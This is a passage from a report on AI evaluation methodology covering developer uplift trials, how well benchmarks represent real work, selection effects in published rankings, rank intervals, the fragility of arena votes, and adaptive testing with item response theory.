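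METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. By then, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and more of them declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective.

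Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 30% of them and makes no difference to the rest. Over all the tasks, AI saves 15% of the time. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the other half make up only 15 of every 85 submitted, and the measured saving is 9%. If the developer withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is zero.

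Both kinds of selection therefore tend to hide a speed-up, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit of AI. Unfinished tasks may add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they could not use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short.

It is unclear which way other problems bias the result. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. Others said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. METR concludes that AI probably helped these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more. Developers' own estimates cannot settle how much more, because the first trial showed that such estimates can be quite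 unreliable.

One remedy is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

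Participants in this design cannot withhold tasks, and those who dislike working without AI have no reason to stay away, because everyone gets one. But the result covers only one task, and it compares two AI models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI. The earlier trials covered a wider range of real work, drawn from 143 software projects in the second trial alone.

### Comparing benchmarks with the labour market

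*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market. It uses O*NET, a government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into tasks and activities. A language model matched a sample of the benchmarks' tasks to these categories, and human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time.

The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. (A later study cites this work for a figure of 3.5%, so the number appears to depend on the version or on which jobs count.) Other fields get little attention even though much of their work happens on computers:

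| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check. Reweighting this collection to match the labour market would be possible, but the result would be fragile because some fields have very few examples. Legal work has only about 58 of the 19,179, and these may come from the parts of legal work that are easiest to grade.

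GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, was among the broadest that Wang and colleagues examined. It covers 47.8% of the fields of work and 58.5% of the skills they considered. These figures count a field as covered however few tasks it has, so they measure breadth, not whether the tasks are spread across fields in the right proportions.

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI chose GDPval's 44 occupations. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and within each sector picked the occupations, mainly in knowledge work, with the highest total pay. Workers supplied 30 tasks for each occupation, so a plain average over the tasks gives every occupation the same weight, however many people it employs. GDPval is a good basis for claims about large, well-paid office occupations, but it covers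 fewer than 5% of all US occupations.

Wan and colleagues wanted to cover the rest. Their suite, EconEvals, can produce test questions for all 2,087 of O*NET's detailed work activities, such as "Maintain medical records". They first searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for real requests and got at least 50 questions for each of 143 activities, or 6.9% of the total. They estimate that a much more expensive search would raise this to 38.6%.

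For the other activities, a language model played a worker in the relevant job and wrote requests. A second check kept only those that were realistic and contained all the information needed for an answer. Wan and colleagues estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. But they consider GDPval's data better, because its tasks test agents and tools and ask for finished pieces of work. EconEvals therefore tests less of what each kind of work involves, although it covers more kinds. Like METR's tasks, its requests are also cleaner than most real assignments, because they contain everything needed to answer them.

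### What usage data leave out

Records of how people use AI contain real requests, but they may not be representative, because people mostly ask AI to do what they already trust it to do. The records therefore tend to omit tasks on which users expect AI to fail. METR's second trial had the opposite problem, because developers withheld tasks on which AI helped most.

Suppose half of the tasks in a job are routine and half are difficult, and an AI succeeds on 90% of the routine tasks and 30% of the difficult ones. Its success rate on the whole job is 60%. If nine in ten of the requests that users send are routine, its success rate on usage data is 84%. A new model then succeeds on 95% of the routine tasks and 50% of the difficult ones. Users trust it more, so difficult tasks now make up 40% of their requests. The success rate on usage data falls to 77%, although the new model is better at both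 kinds of task.

Wan and colleagues found evidence that usage data miss a lot of work. Of the tasks they estimated current models could speed up substantially, 79% showed little use of Claude in Anthropic's published statistics. The estimate comes from language models that simulated workers, so it may overstate what AI can do. Low use may also have causes other than lack of trust. In the simulations, the main obstacles beyond the limits of chatbots themselves were privacy and companies' internal systems.

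The objection seems to matter less for rankings than for success rates. Wan and colleagues tested ten models on generated questions for 20 activities that the usage data covered and 20 that it did not. The models ranked similarly on the two sets, with an average correlation of 0.86. But the same method produced both sets of questions, which could make them more alike than the real work is. On the 20 activities with both real and generated questions, the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.67.

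Matching the requests to work activities also changed the results somewhat. gpt-oss-120B tied for first place on a random sample of public requests but clearly led on the questions sorted by activity. Usage data are the right source for a claim about how well a model serves its current users, but evidence for claims about work in general should also include tasks from people who do not yet use AI for that work.

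### Weighting tasks by time or price

Even if the tasks match the work perfectly, evaluators must still decide how much each one should count. An average over tasks gives a ten-minute job the same weight as a full day's work, while an employer may care more about hours or money. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, built a benchmark of 100 office tasks that can be weighted equally, by hours or by money. They timed people on each task, which took 2.3 hours on average, and gave each task a market price.

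| Model | Average score | Time-weighted score | Price-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempt | 27.79 | 54.45 | 144.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | 30.13 | 93.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | 34.73 | 106.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | 31.29 | 95.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | 27.14 | 79.33 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | 30.81 | 76.97 |

GLM-5.2 has the highest average score of the five models, but it ranks fourth when tasks are weighted by time and third when they are weighted by price. Qwen3.7-Plus leads on both weighted scores. These scores appear to be totals in hours and dollars. If so, Qwen3.7-Plus earned credit for about 15% of the benchmark's 232 hours of work, and GLM-5.2 for about 13%.

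These changes in ranking are weak evidence about the models themselves. GLM-5.2 led by only 0.4 points on 100 tasks, which could easily be noise, and weighting gives a few long or expensive tasks more influence. The prices are also rough, because only about a fifth came from practitioners who had outsourced similar work and experts estimated the rest.

A weighted average can still hide failures that matter to particular users. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite a widely used hospital sepsis-prediction system that missed 67% of cases despite strong results in its developer's own validation. They recommend reporting results separately for each group of users and each setting. They collected their cases as examples of the problem, so the cases do not show how common it is.

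The weights in OfficeVal also apply only to the tasks that passed selection. Office workers proposed 1,715 tasks, and experts rejected 1,120 of them at the first stage because they did not reflect a real need or lacked a clear description or result. Further rounds removed tasks that were too short, too simple or impractical, leaving 100. Zhou and colleagues then deleted any subjective requirements that they could not grade reliably. The price of a task may well include what a client pays for good judgement or taste, but neither counts towards the score.

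## Detecting selection effects in a published comparison

Readers cannot tell from headline scores alone whether the choice of tasks or opponents decided a ranking. They need item-level results, which record how each system did on each task or who won each comparison. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such data are essential for diagnosing what is wrong with an evaluation.

Readers often lack the task-level records they need to detect selection effects. SWE-bench's maintainers do publish each leaderboard entry's result on every task. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish labels for individual tasks when it found about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken. Companies also promote models with scores on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check. Even complete records cover only the published results,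 so readers cannot use them to tell how many other variants a developer tested.

### Leaving out one group at a time

The simplest check is to remove one type of task and recalculate the scores. Suppose model A leads by D points overall, and one type of task makes up a share s of the benchmark. If A leads by d points on that type, its lead on the rest is

(D − s × d) / (1 − s).

Removing a task reverses the lead if the task's share of the benchmark (s) times the lead on that task (d) is greater than the overall lead (D). In the office example from the previous section, Model X led by 6.6 points overall and by 10 points on programming, which made up 80% of the benchmark. Programming therefore contributed 8 points, more than the overall lead, and without it X trails by 7 points.

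This check can miss a problem when two groups resemble each other. If the benchmark had listed its programming tasks as two equal groups, removing either one would still leave X 4.3 points ahead. The check also can't detect the effect of a type of task that the builders never included.

The equivalent check for head-to-head results is to remove one family of opponents and refit the ratings. Close rankings often change when any data are removed, so the result should be compared with random removals of the same size, as in Fleisig and colleagues' test on arena votes.

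### Removing flawed tasks

Readers can also remove tasks that an audit has flagged. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes an AI agent that inspects each task's instructions, software environment and grading. It reported major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For two agent benchmarks, the researchers recalculated the public leaderboards without the flagged tasks:

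| Benchmark and tasks removed | Leader's score before | Leader's score after | Largest move among the new top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, major problems | 79.2% | 84.1% | 4 places |
| SWE-bench Verified, all problems | 79.2% | 90.8% | 8 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2, major problems | 82.2% | 87.7% | 5 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2, all problems | 82.2% | 90.8% | 7 places |

The leader stayed first in every case. The large changes in rank further down are weak evidence about the systems, because their scores were so close. On SWE-bench Verified, only 2.6 points, or 13 tasks, separated 4th place from 15th.

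As with the corrected physics scores on Humanity's Last Exam, some of the rise in scores may come from removing tasks that agents usually fail, because the auditing agent could see how earlier attempts had gone. But it also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, and human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major problems sampled from SWE-bench Verified, so most of the rise from removing tasks with major problems is probably a real correction. The case for removing tasks with minor problems is weaker, because the audit defines minor problems as ones that an expert could work around.

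Repairing a benchmark can also lower scores. *UTBoost* (2025) strengthened tests in SWE-bench Lite that had accepted incorrect work. The leader's score fell from 48.3% to 46.3%, and some neighbouring entries swapped places. A few bad questions can affect rankings much more when strong models answer nearly everything else correctly. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place.

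### The break-even threshold

A different calculation is needed for tasks that the benchmark excludes. The first section split a target population into kept and excluded tasks, with W as the excluded share. Let c be the amount by which a model's lead shrinks between the kept and the excluded tasks. Its lead on the excluded tasks is then the kept lead minus c, so

target lead = (1 − W) × kept lead + W × (kept lead − c) = kept lead − W × c.

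The lead therefore reverses when

c > kept lead / W.

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold. In the first section's example, the kept lead is 6 points and the excluded share is 0.6, so the threshold is 10 points.

If a comparison excludes a share W of the task population, a model that leads by more than W / (1 − W) on the included tasks would stay ahead overall even if it failed every excluded task and its rival solved them all. For an excluded share of 0.2, the lead must be more than 25 points. If more than half of the population is excluded, no lead is large enough to be safe without results on the excluded tasks. A reader can calculate the threshold without running anything, but measuring how much the lead shrinks requires those results.

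### The threshold on WN18RR

On WN18RR, the word-sense benchmark from the first section, DistMult led ConvE on the kept candidates, but ConvE led on the full lists. Li calculated the threshold by dividing DistMult's lead of 0.0057 on the kept candidates by the average excluded share of 0.634, which gives 0.0090. The measured change was 0.0253, nearly three times the threshold. ConvE led by about 0.0196 on the excluded candidates.

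Measuring that change took far more work than calculating the threshold, because models of this type cannot score a word sense they never saw in training. Li had to retrain them on a larger set of links that covered the excluded senses.

This reversal, the only one Li found, is fragile. DistMult's lead on the kept candidates was about 2.4 times its standard error, too small to be convincing after correcting for the 15 pairs tested. The lead was clear in only two of five training runs, while ConvE's lead on the full lists was clear in all five. After Li reweighted by number of links, DistMult led by 0.0034, which is within the margin of error.

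The reversal also disappeared under reciprocal rank, the other common score for this task. DistMult led by 0.0146 on the kept candidates and by 0.0087 on all candidates. The choice of score mattered more than the choice to exclude candidates. On the kept candidates alone, the two scores ranked 6 of the 15 pairs in opposite orders.

Reversals may be more common in other fields. Li cites earlier work on predicting where cells chemically modify proteins. In that work, a change that had seemed to improve a model made it worse in seven of eight tasks once the test drew its wrong answers from a more realistic population. In a similar study of drugs and their targets, adding the excluded cases lowered every model's score but did not change which of the two trained models scored higher.

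### An audit of ten benchmarks

Using the threshold requires the excluded share, which readers often cannot work out. In Li's audit of ten widely reused benchmarks, three had no available list of the full population. One came from a 2013 snapshot of the database Freebase that nobody distributes any more, another needed outside data on authors, and the terms of the review site Yelp restricted the third.

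Published descriptions did not always help. Li tried to rebuild each benchmark from its stated rules and measured the overlap, meaning the items in both versions as a share of the items in either. Five of the ten had undocumented restrictions or differed from their stated rules:

- For WN18, the parent of WN18RR, the stated rule gave an overlap of only 15%. The best simple rule that Li could find reached 60%.
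- FB15k-237 lacks 71 entities that its rule should have kept.
- The descriptions of YAGO3-10 refer to entities with at least ten relations. A stricter rule, which keeps a fact only if the entities at both ends have at least ten facts, fits better, with an overlap of 97%.
- ogbl-citation2 tests a 2019 paper only if it has at least six references within the dataset.
- Amazon-Book contains only about a third of the users who meet its stated rule.

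Li chose these benchmarks because researchers reuse them often, so they are not a random sample. The audit also shows only what the benchmarks exclude, not how the exclusions affect rankings.

### Random and matched subsets

When results are available for both a benchmark and the larger pool it came from, a reader can count how many pairs of systems switch order between the two. Some will switch by chance. Suppose models A and B disagree on 200 of the pool's 1,000 questions, with A right on 110 of these and B on 90. A leads by 2 points on the full pool, but B leads on about 18% of random subsets of 250 questions.

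The count is therefore informative only when compared with the counts for random subsets of the same size. If the benchmark's count is higher than nearly all of these, its questions differ from the pool in some way that affects how systems rank. That difference may just be difficulty, because weak systems guess more on hard questions, which makes their order more random. A fairer comparison uses random subsets that match the benchmark in subject and difficulty.

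On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, 113 pairs of systems unrelated to its panel switched order, compared with 6 to 19 pairs on random subsets with the same mix of subjects. Difficulty and the position of the correct answer can explain much of this difference. When the subsets also matched the kept questions in difficulty, 28 to 48 pairs switched, and when they matched in the position of the correct answer too, 46 to 63 did.

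Difficulty estimates must come from systems other than the ones being compared. Otherwise, a system's lucky answers affect which questions are classed as easy. Matching also covers only the features that were measured, so an excess over matched subsets doesn't show what caused it.

### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. Test makers developed the idea to find exam questions that put some groups of people at a disadvantage. For language models, the groups can be model families, such as Llama and Qwen.

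One common test uses logistic regression, a method listed in Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning*. The regression uses a system's total score and family to predict whether it answers a question correctly. If including the family improves the prediction, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF).

Suppose two families are equally able, but some questions favour one of them by 1 in log-odds. On a question of medium difficulty, the favoured family has a 62% chance of answering correctly and the other has a 38% chance. If half of a benchmark's questions favour the first family by this much, 30% favour the second and the rest are neutral, the first family leads by about 5 points.

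Differential item functioning (DIF) between model families appears to be common. Li describes a 2026 study by Lee, Cho and colleagues that compared models derived from Llama and Qwen on six benchmarks. In five of them, more than a third of the questions showed large DIF. The two families nearly tied on two of the benchmarks, but choosing questions by two features that predicted which family they favoured could give either one a lead of 6 to 11 points. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies the same test to people and chatbots on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam, where a student and a chatbot with equal scores may have different strengths.

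The test cannot detect a bias that favours one model family equally on every question, because it measures overall ability with those same questions. The family just looks more able. A question can also show DIF without being unfair. A family trained heavily on mathematics will do better on mathematics questions than other families with the same total score, and users may want a benchmark to include those questions.

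A related approach tests the whole comparison instead of single questions. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (2024), a statistics paper, estimates the difference between two groups twice, once as a plain average over questions and once with a method that DIF hardly affects. If the two estimates differ by more than noise can explain, the plain average probably depends on the particular questions in the test.

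The same reasoning can identify a single unusual model. Land examined questions whose answer keys seemed wrong and found that one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) agreed with those keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Ability wouldn't explain agreement with wrong answers, so contamination or tuning to the benchmark is more likely than a selection effect.

### Choosing questions with half of the models

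Choosing questions based on a model's answers and then scoring the model on those same answers distorts its score, as happens with panel filters. One solution is to use half of the models to choose the questions and score only the other half.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this for five benchmarks and five model families. They split the models into two halves by owner, the person or organisation that released them, and used the first half to estimate each question's DIF between families. Within each group of questions with a similar subject and difficulty, they kept the 50% with the least DIF. They scored the second half of the models on these questions, then swapped the two halves and repeated the process.

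The new rankings agreed closely with the original ones. Kendall's tau was between 0.90 and 0.95, and at most 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. Results were very different for near-ties, which are pairs from different families that scored within 1 point of each other on the full benchmark. The table shows how many near-ties changed order, next to the median for random subsets with the same size and mix of questions.

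| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order of two nearly tied models on the full benchmark predicted their order on the low-DIF questions barely better than chance. On WinoGrande, using only the low-DIF questions changed the order of nearly tied models no more than expected by chance, but a third of these pairs also changed order on random subsets.

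Differences between families explain only part of the effect, because near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than on random subsets, except on WinoGrande. A different method of adjusting for ability reduced the excess in the first four benchmarks to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. No family gained on every benchmark, so the reversals do not show that benchmarks in general favour one developer.

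Splitting by owner may also leak information between the halves, because different owners often adapt the same base model. A Llama derivative in one half may share weaknesses with the Llama derivatives in the other half that helped choose its questions. Zheng and Yang's result supports the conclusion that a lead of less than 1 point should not count as evidence that one model is better unless the lead persists when the questions change. They do not make the broader claim that the low-DIF questions make a better test.

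### Intervals for ranks

A rank interval is the range of places a system could hold, given the data. With item-level results, the interval can be computed from paired tests, which compare two systems on the same tasks and are more sensitive than comparing two separate averages. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, A solves 30 that B fails and B solves 20 that A fails. A leads by 2 percentage points, but two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 20% of the time.

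Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build a rank interval for each model by testing it against every other model, with a correction for the number of tests. The best rank the model could have is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If 1 of 10 models is significantly better than a model and 4 are significantly worse, its interval runs from 2nd to 6th place.

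A common alternative, the bootstrap, redraws the data many times and records how the ranks vary. Its intervals can be far too narrow when models are equally good, because each redrawn dataset tends to repeat the chance ordering in the original. In simulations with such ties, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the paired tests.

These intervals can be wide at the top of a leaderboard. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks and fail the same 51, so only 164 tasks can separate them. The top thirty entries fall into three tiers, or two after correcting for the number of statistical tests.

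Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate where a model is likely to rank on a new task. They find its rank interval on each existing task, sort the lower and upper ends separately, and cut off the extremes. A 95% interval needs at least 39 tasks, because with fewer there is nothing to cut off and the interval covers every rank.

This prediction assumes that new tasks come from the same population as the old ones. If a benchmark contains only coding tasks, the interval gives a model's probable range of ranks on another coding task. Rank intervals therefore measure noise, and a narrow one does not rule out a selection effect.

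### How a few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of results whose removal would change first place. Their method estimates how much each result affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential ones and refits the ratings. The refit confirms every change they report, but the search may miss smaller sets that would also change first place.

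| Data | Judge | Results removed | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
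| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places. Removing just two votes moved the second-placed version into first. It had lost one of those votes to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th.

Surprising losses have the most influence because a Bradley-Terry fit sets ratings so that each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. If a model had a 95% chance of winning a comparison that it lost, removing that loss leaves it 0.95 wins above expectation. Even so, with 3,000 other votes against evenly matched opponents, its rating would rise by only about 0.2 Elo points. Removing two votes can change first place only if the gap between the leaders is far smaller than the usual margin of error.

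MT-bench was much more robust, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be due to its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, so fewer of them have similar scores.

A ranking that depends on a few votes is fragile, but not necessarily biased. In basketball, removing 17 of nearly 110,000 game results was enough to change the top-ranked team. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good and A wins 501 of 1,000 votes. Removing three of A's wins puts B ahead, even though the choice of prompts didn't favour A.

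A biased ranking can also be very stable. If models A and B are equally good across all the work that matters, but the evaluators use only coding prompts, A might win 700 votes to 300. Putting B ahead would then require removing 401 of A's wins. More coding votes would make A's lead look even more secure, and only votes on other kinds of work could show that the models are equally good.

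## Tests that choose questions for each system

Most benchmarks give every model the same questions, but a question that is too easy or too hard for a model reveals little about its ability. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. Educational testers developed the method for people, and several research groups now use it on language models.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe one such test, called ATLAS. It first needs the results of many earlier models, the calibration models, from which item response theory estimates the difficulty and discrimination of each question. A new model then goes through a loop:

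1. Start with an ability estimate of zero, the middle of the scale, and ask the question whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Score the answer and update the estimate.
3. Calculate how informative each unused question would be at that ability, and ask one of the best five, chosen at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error of the estimate falls below a set limit. ATLAS asks at least 30 questions and at most 500.

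### How much one question reveals

In the two-parameter model, where a is a question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly,

information = a² × p × (1 − p).

With a discrimination of 1, a question that the model solves half the time has an information of 0.25. A question that it solves 95% of the time has 0.0475, so the first reveals about five times as much. (ATLAS also allows for guessing, which changes the formula slightly.)

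The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 requires 45 questions that the model has a 50% chance of solving, or 234 that it has a 95% chance of solving. Doubling the questions' discrimination quadruples the information from each one, so 12 questions with even odds would be enough.

The same reasoning applies to opponents. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison gives the most information when the two sides are evenly matched, so Xu and colleagues' tournament pairs a new model with opponents close to its current rating. Evaluators who only want to find the best model can also drop weak candidates early and spend the remaining tests on the likely winners. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, that such methods may identify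 a winner without giving full scores.

### One scale for different questions

Suppose one model correctly answers half of a set of questions with difficulty −1, and another correctly answers half of a set with difficulty +1. Their accuracy is the same, but their estimated abilities are −1 and +1. With a discrimination of 1, the second model would have an 88% chance of answering each of the first model's questions correctly.

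An adaptive test can therefore remove the distortion caused by giving one model easier questions than another. Random subsets can cause the same distortion. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) measures it as a common shift, the average difference between models' scores on a subset and on the full benchmark. This shift doesn't affect the ranking if every model takes the same subset, because it raises or lowers all the scores together, but if each model takes its own subset, the shifts differ and can change the ranking unless the scores account for difficulty.

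### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested an adaptive method on models in training, whose ability changes a great deal over time. They estimated question parameters for six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models, then evaluated six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each.

The researchers compared three methods to separate the effect of adaptive selection from the effect of the ability score. One calculated accuracy on random questions, another estimated ability from random questions, and Fluid Benchmarking estimated ability from adaptively chosen ones. The table shows two of their measures, and lower is better for both. Rank distance is how far a model's predicted rank is from its rank on a second benchmark meant to test the same ability. Variation is the total movement of the score between checkpoints, relative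 to its net change over the training run, so a perfectly steady rise would score about 1.

| Measure | Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank distance | Random, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank distance | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation | Random, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
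| Variation | Random, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Variation | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, adaptive selection hardly improves the prediction of ranks on the second benchmark, and most of the gain comes from using ability instead of accuracy. Adaptive selection still cuts the variation by more than half, which helps developers see whether a model is improving during training.

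The number of questions needed also changes during training. When Hofmann and colleagues ran the test until it reached a fixed precision, the test needed about 20 questions for one model early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Fluid Benchmarking also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. Its 100-question MMLU tests contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random sample. Strong and weak models do about equally well on many mislabelled questions, so these have low discrimination and the method rarely selects them.

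### Adaptive tests since 2025

ATLAS uses over 3,000 calibration models, far more than Fluid Benchmarking. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 5,600 questions, it needed 41 questions on average. Its ability estimates differed from the full-set estimates by 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. The advantage was smaller when Li and colleagues converted the estimates into ordinary accuracy. The average error was 2.0 points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random questions, and on TruthfulQA the random questions did slightly better (2.1 against 2.3). ATLAS's main benefit is therefore that it needs fewer questions.

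*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. With ten questions, adaptive selection predicted full scores on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. With 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight. The adaptive advantage lasted longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks, where random selection needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptive ones.

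*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to graded scores, such as ratings of a piece of writing. The test stops once it can tell the models apart. With 2% of the full testing budget, its rankings reached a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the true ones, 0.13 more than random sampling, but one pair of models in eight was still in the wrong order. Ling and colleagues say that closely matched models may need almost the whole benchmark. They also recommend publishing the full sequence of questions each model received, because different sequences make results harder to compare and reproduce.

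### How calibration affects which questions appear

The information a question provides depends on the square of its discrimination, so an adaptive test tends to pick questions with high estimated discrimination. Some of these estimates are high only by luck, as is the top score among several equally good model variants. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. In the second half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Limiting extreme estimates raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

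Such errors can make a test look more precise than it is. ATLAS's strictest setting stops the test when the standard error reaches 0.1, which would correspond to an average error of about 0.08 if the errors were normally distributed. The actual average error on HellaSwag was about twice that. One likely reason is that the standard error is calculated as if the estimated question parameters were exact.

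In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues compared four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods fast enough for large benchmarks could produce unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few calibration models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution.

Favouring high discrimination can also change what a benchmark measures. Suppose a benchmark has mostly coding questions and some law questions, and skill at one barely predicts skill at the other. A single ability scale will then mainly reflect coding, so the law questions will have low discrimination, say 0.3 compared with 1.5 for coding. A coding question that the model has a 98% chance of solving is then more informative about that ability than any law question. The test would almost never choose a law question, however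 long it ran.

### When difficulty depends on the model

An adaptive test assumes that each question is equally difficult for all models of the same ability. This is often false, as shown by questions that differ in difficulty between Llama and Qwen models of the same ability (differential item functioning).

Land's audit found a similar pattern in reward models. It estimated one overall ability for each of 114 models, then a separate ability for each group of questions. Reward models did better than their own average on questions about which answer people prefer, and worse on mathematics. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of overall ability. For a question with a discrimination of 1, an increase of 0.5 standard deviations raises the chance of success from 50% to 62%.

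A larger mismatch can put a model in entirely the wrong place. Suppose half of a question bank is arithmetic and the other half is law. The calibration models all find arithmetic easier, so the arithmetic questions have a difficulty of −1 and the law questions +1, all with a discrimination of 1. A new model is unusually good at law and bad at arithmetic:

| Model | Arithmetic | Law | All questions |
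|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| New model | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The typical model's estimated ability is about 0.5 whichever questions it gets. The new model's estimate depends on its first few answers. If they are right, the estimate rises above zero and the test moves on to law, where the model does well. The estimate then settles near 2.4, which implies a score of 88% on the full bank. If they are wrong, the test stays with arithmetic and the estimate settles near −1.4, which implies a score of 24%. The model's true score is 60%, and its average on a random sample of questions would be close to that.

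Real question banks have easy and hard questions in every subject, so the errors should usually be smaller. ATLAS did fairly well when Li and colleagues left all 321 Mixtral-family models out of the calibration. On ARC, a science test, the average error in predicted accuracy was 3.2 points for ordinary test models and 4.4 for the Mixtral models, while the error in estimated ability rose only from 0.084 to 0.091.

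Evaluators can use a person-fit statistic to check for a mismatch. It measures how unlikely a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets an extreme value. But in the example, the test soon stops including questions on one of the two subjects, so evaluators might never collect the answers that would reveal the mismatch. Including some random questions from each subject would avoid this but make the test longer.

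A single scale is least appropriate when the benchmarks it combines measure different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation in models' abilities across their eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless ones.

### Predicting a full score for a model better than any before

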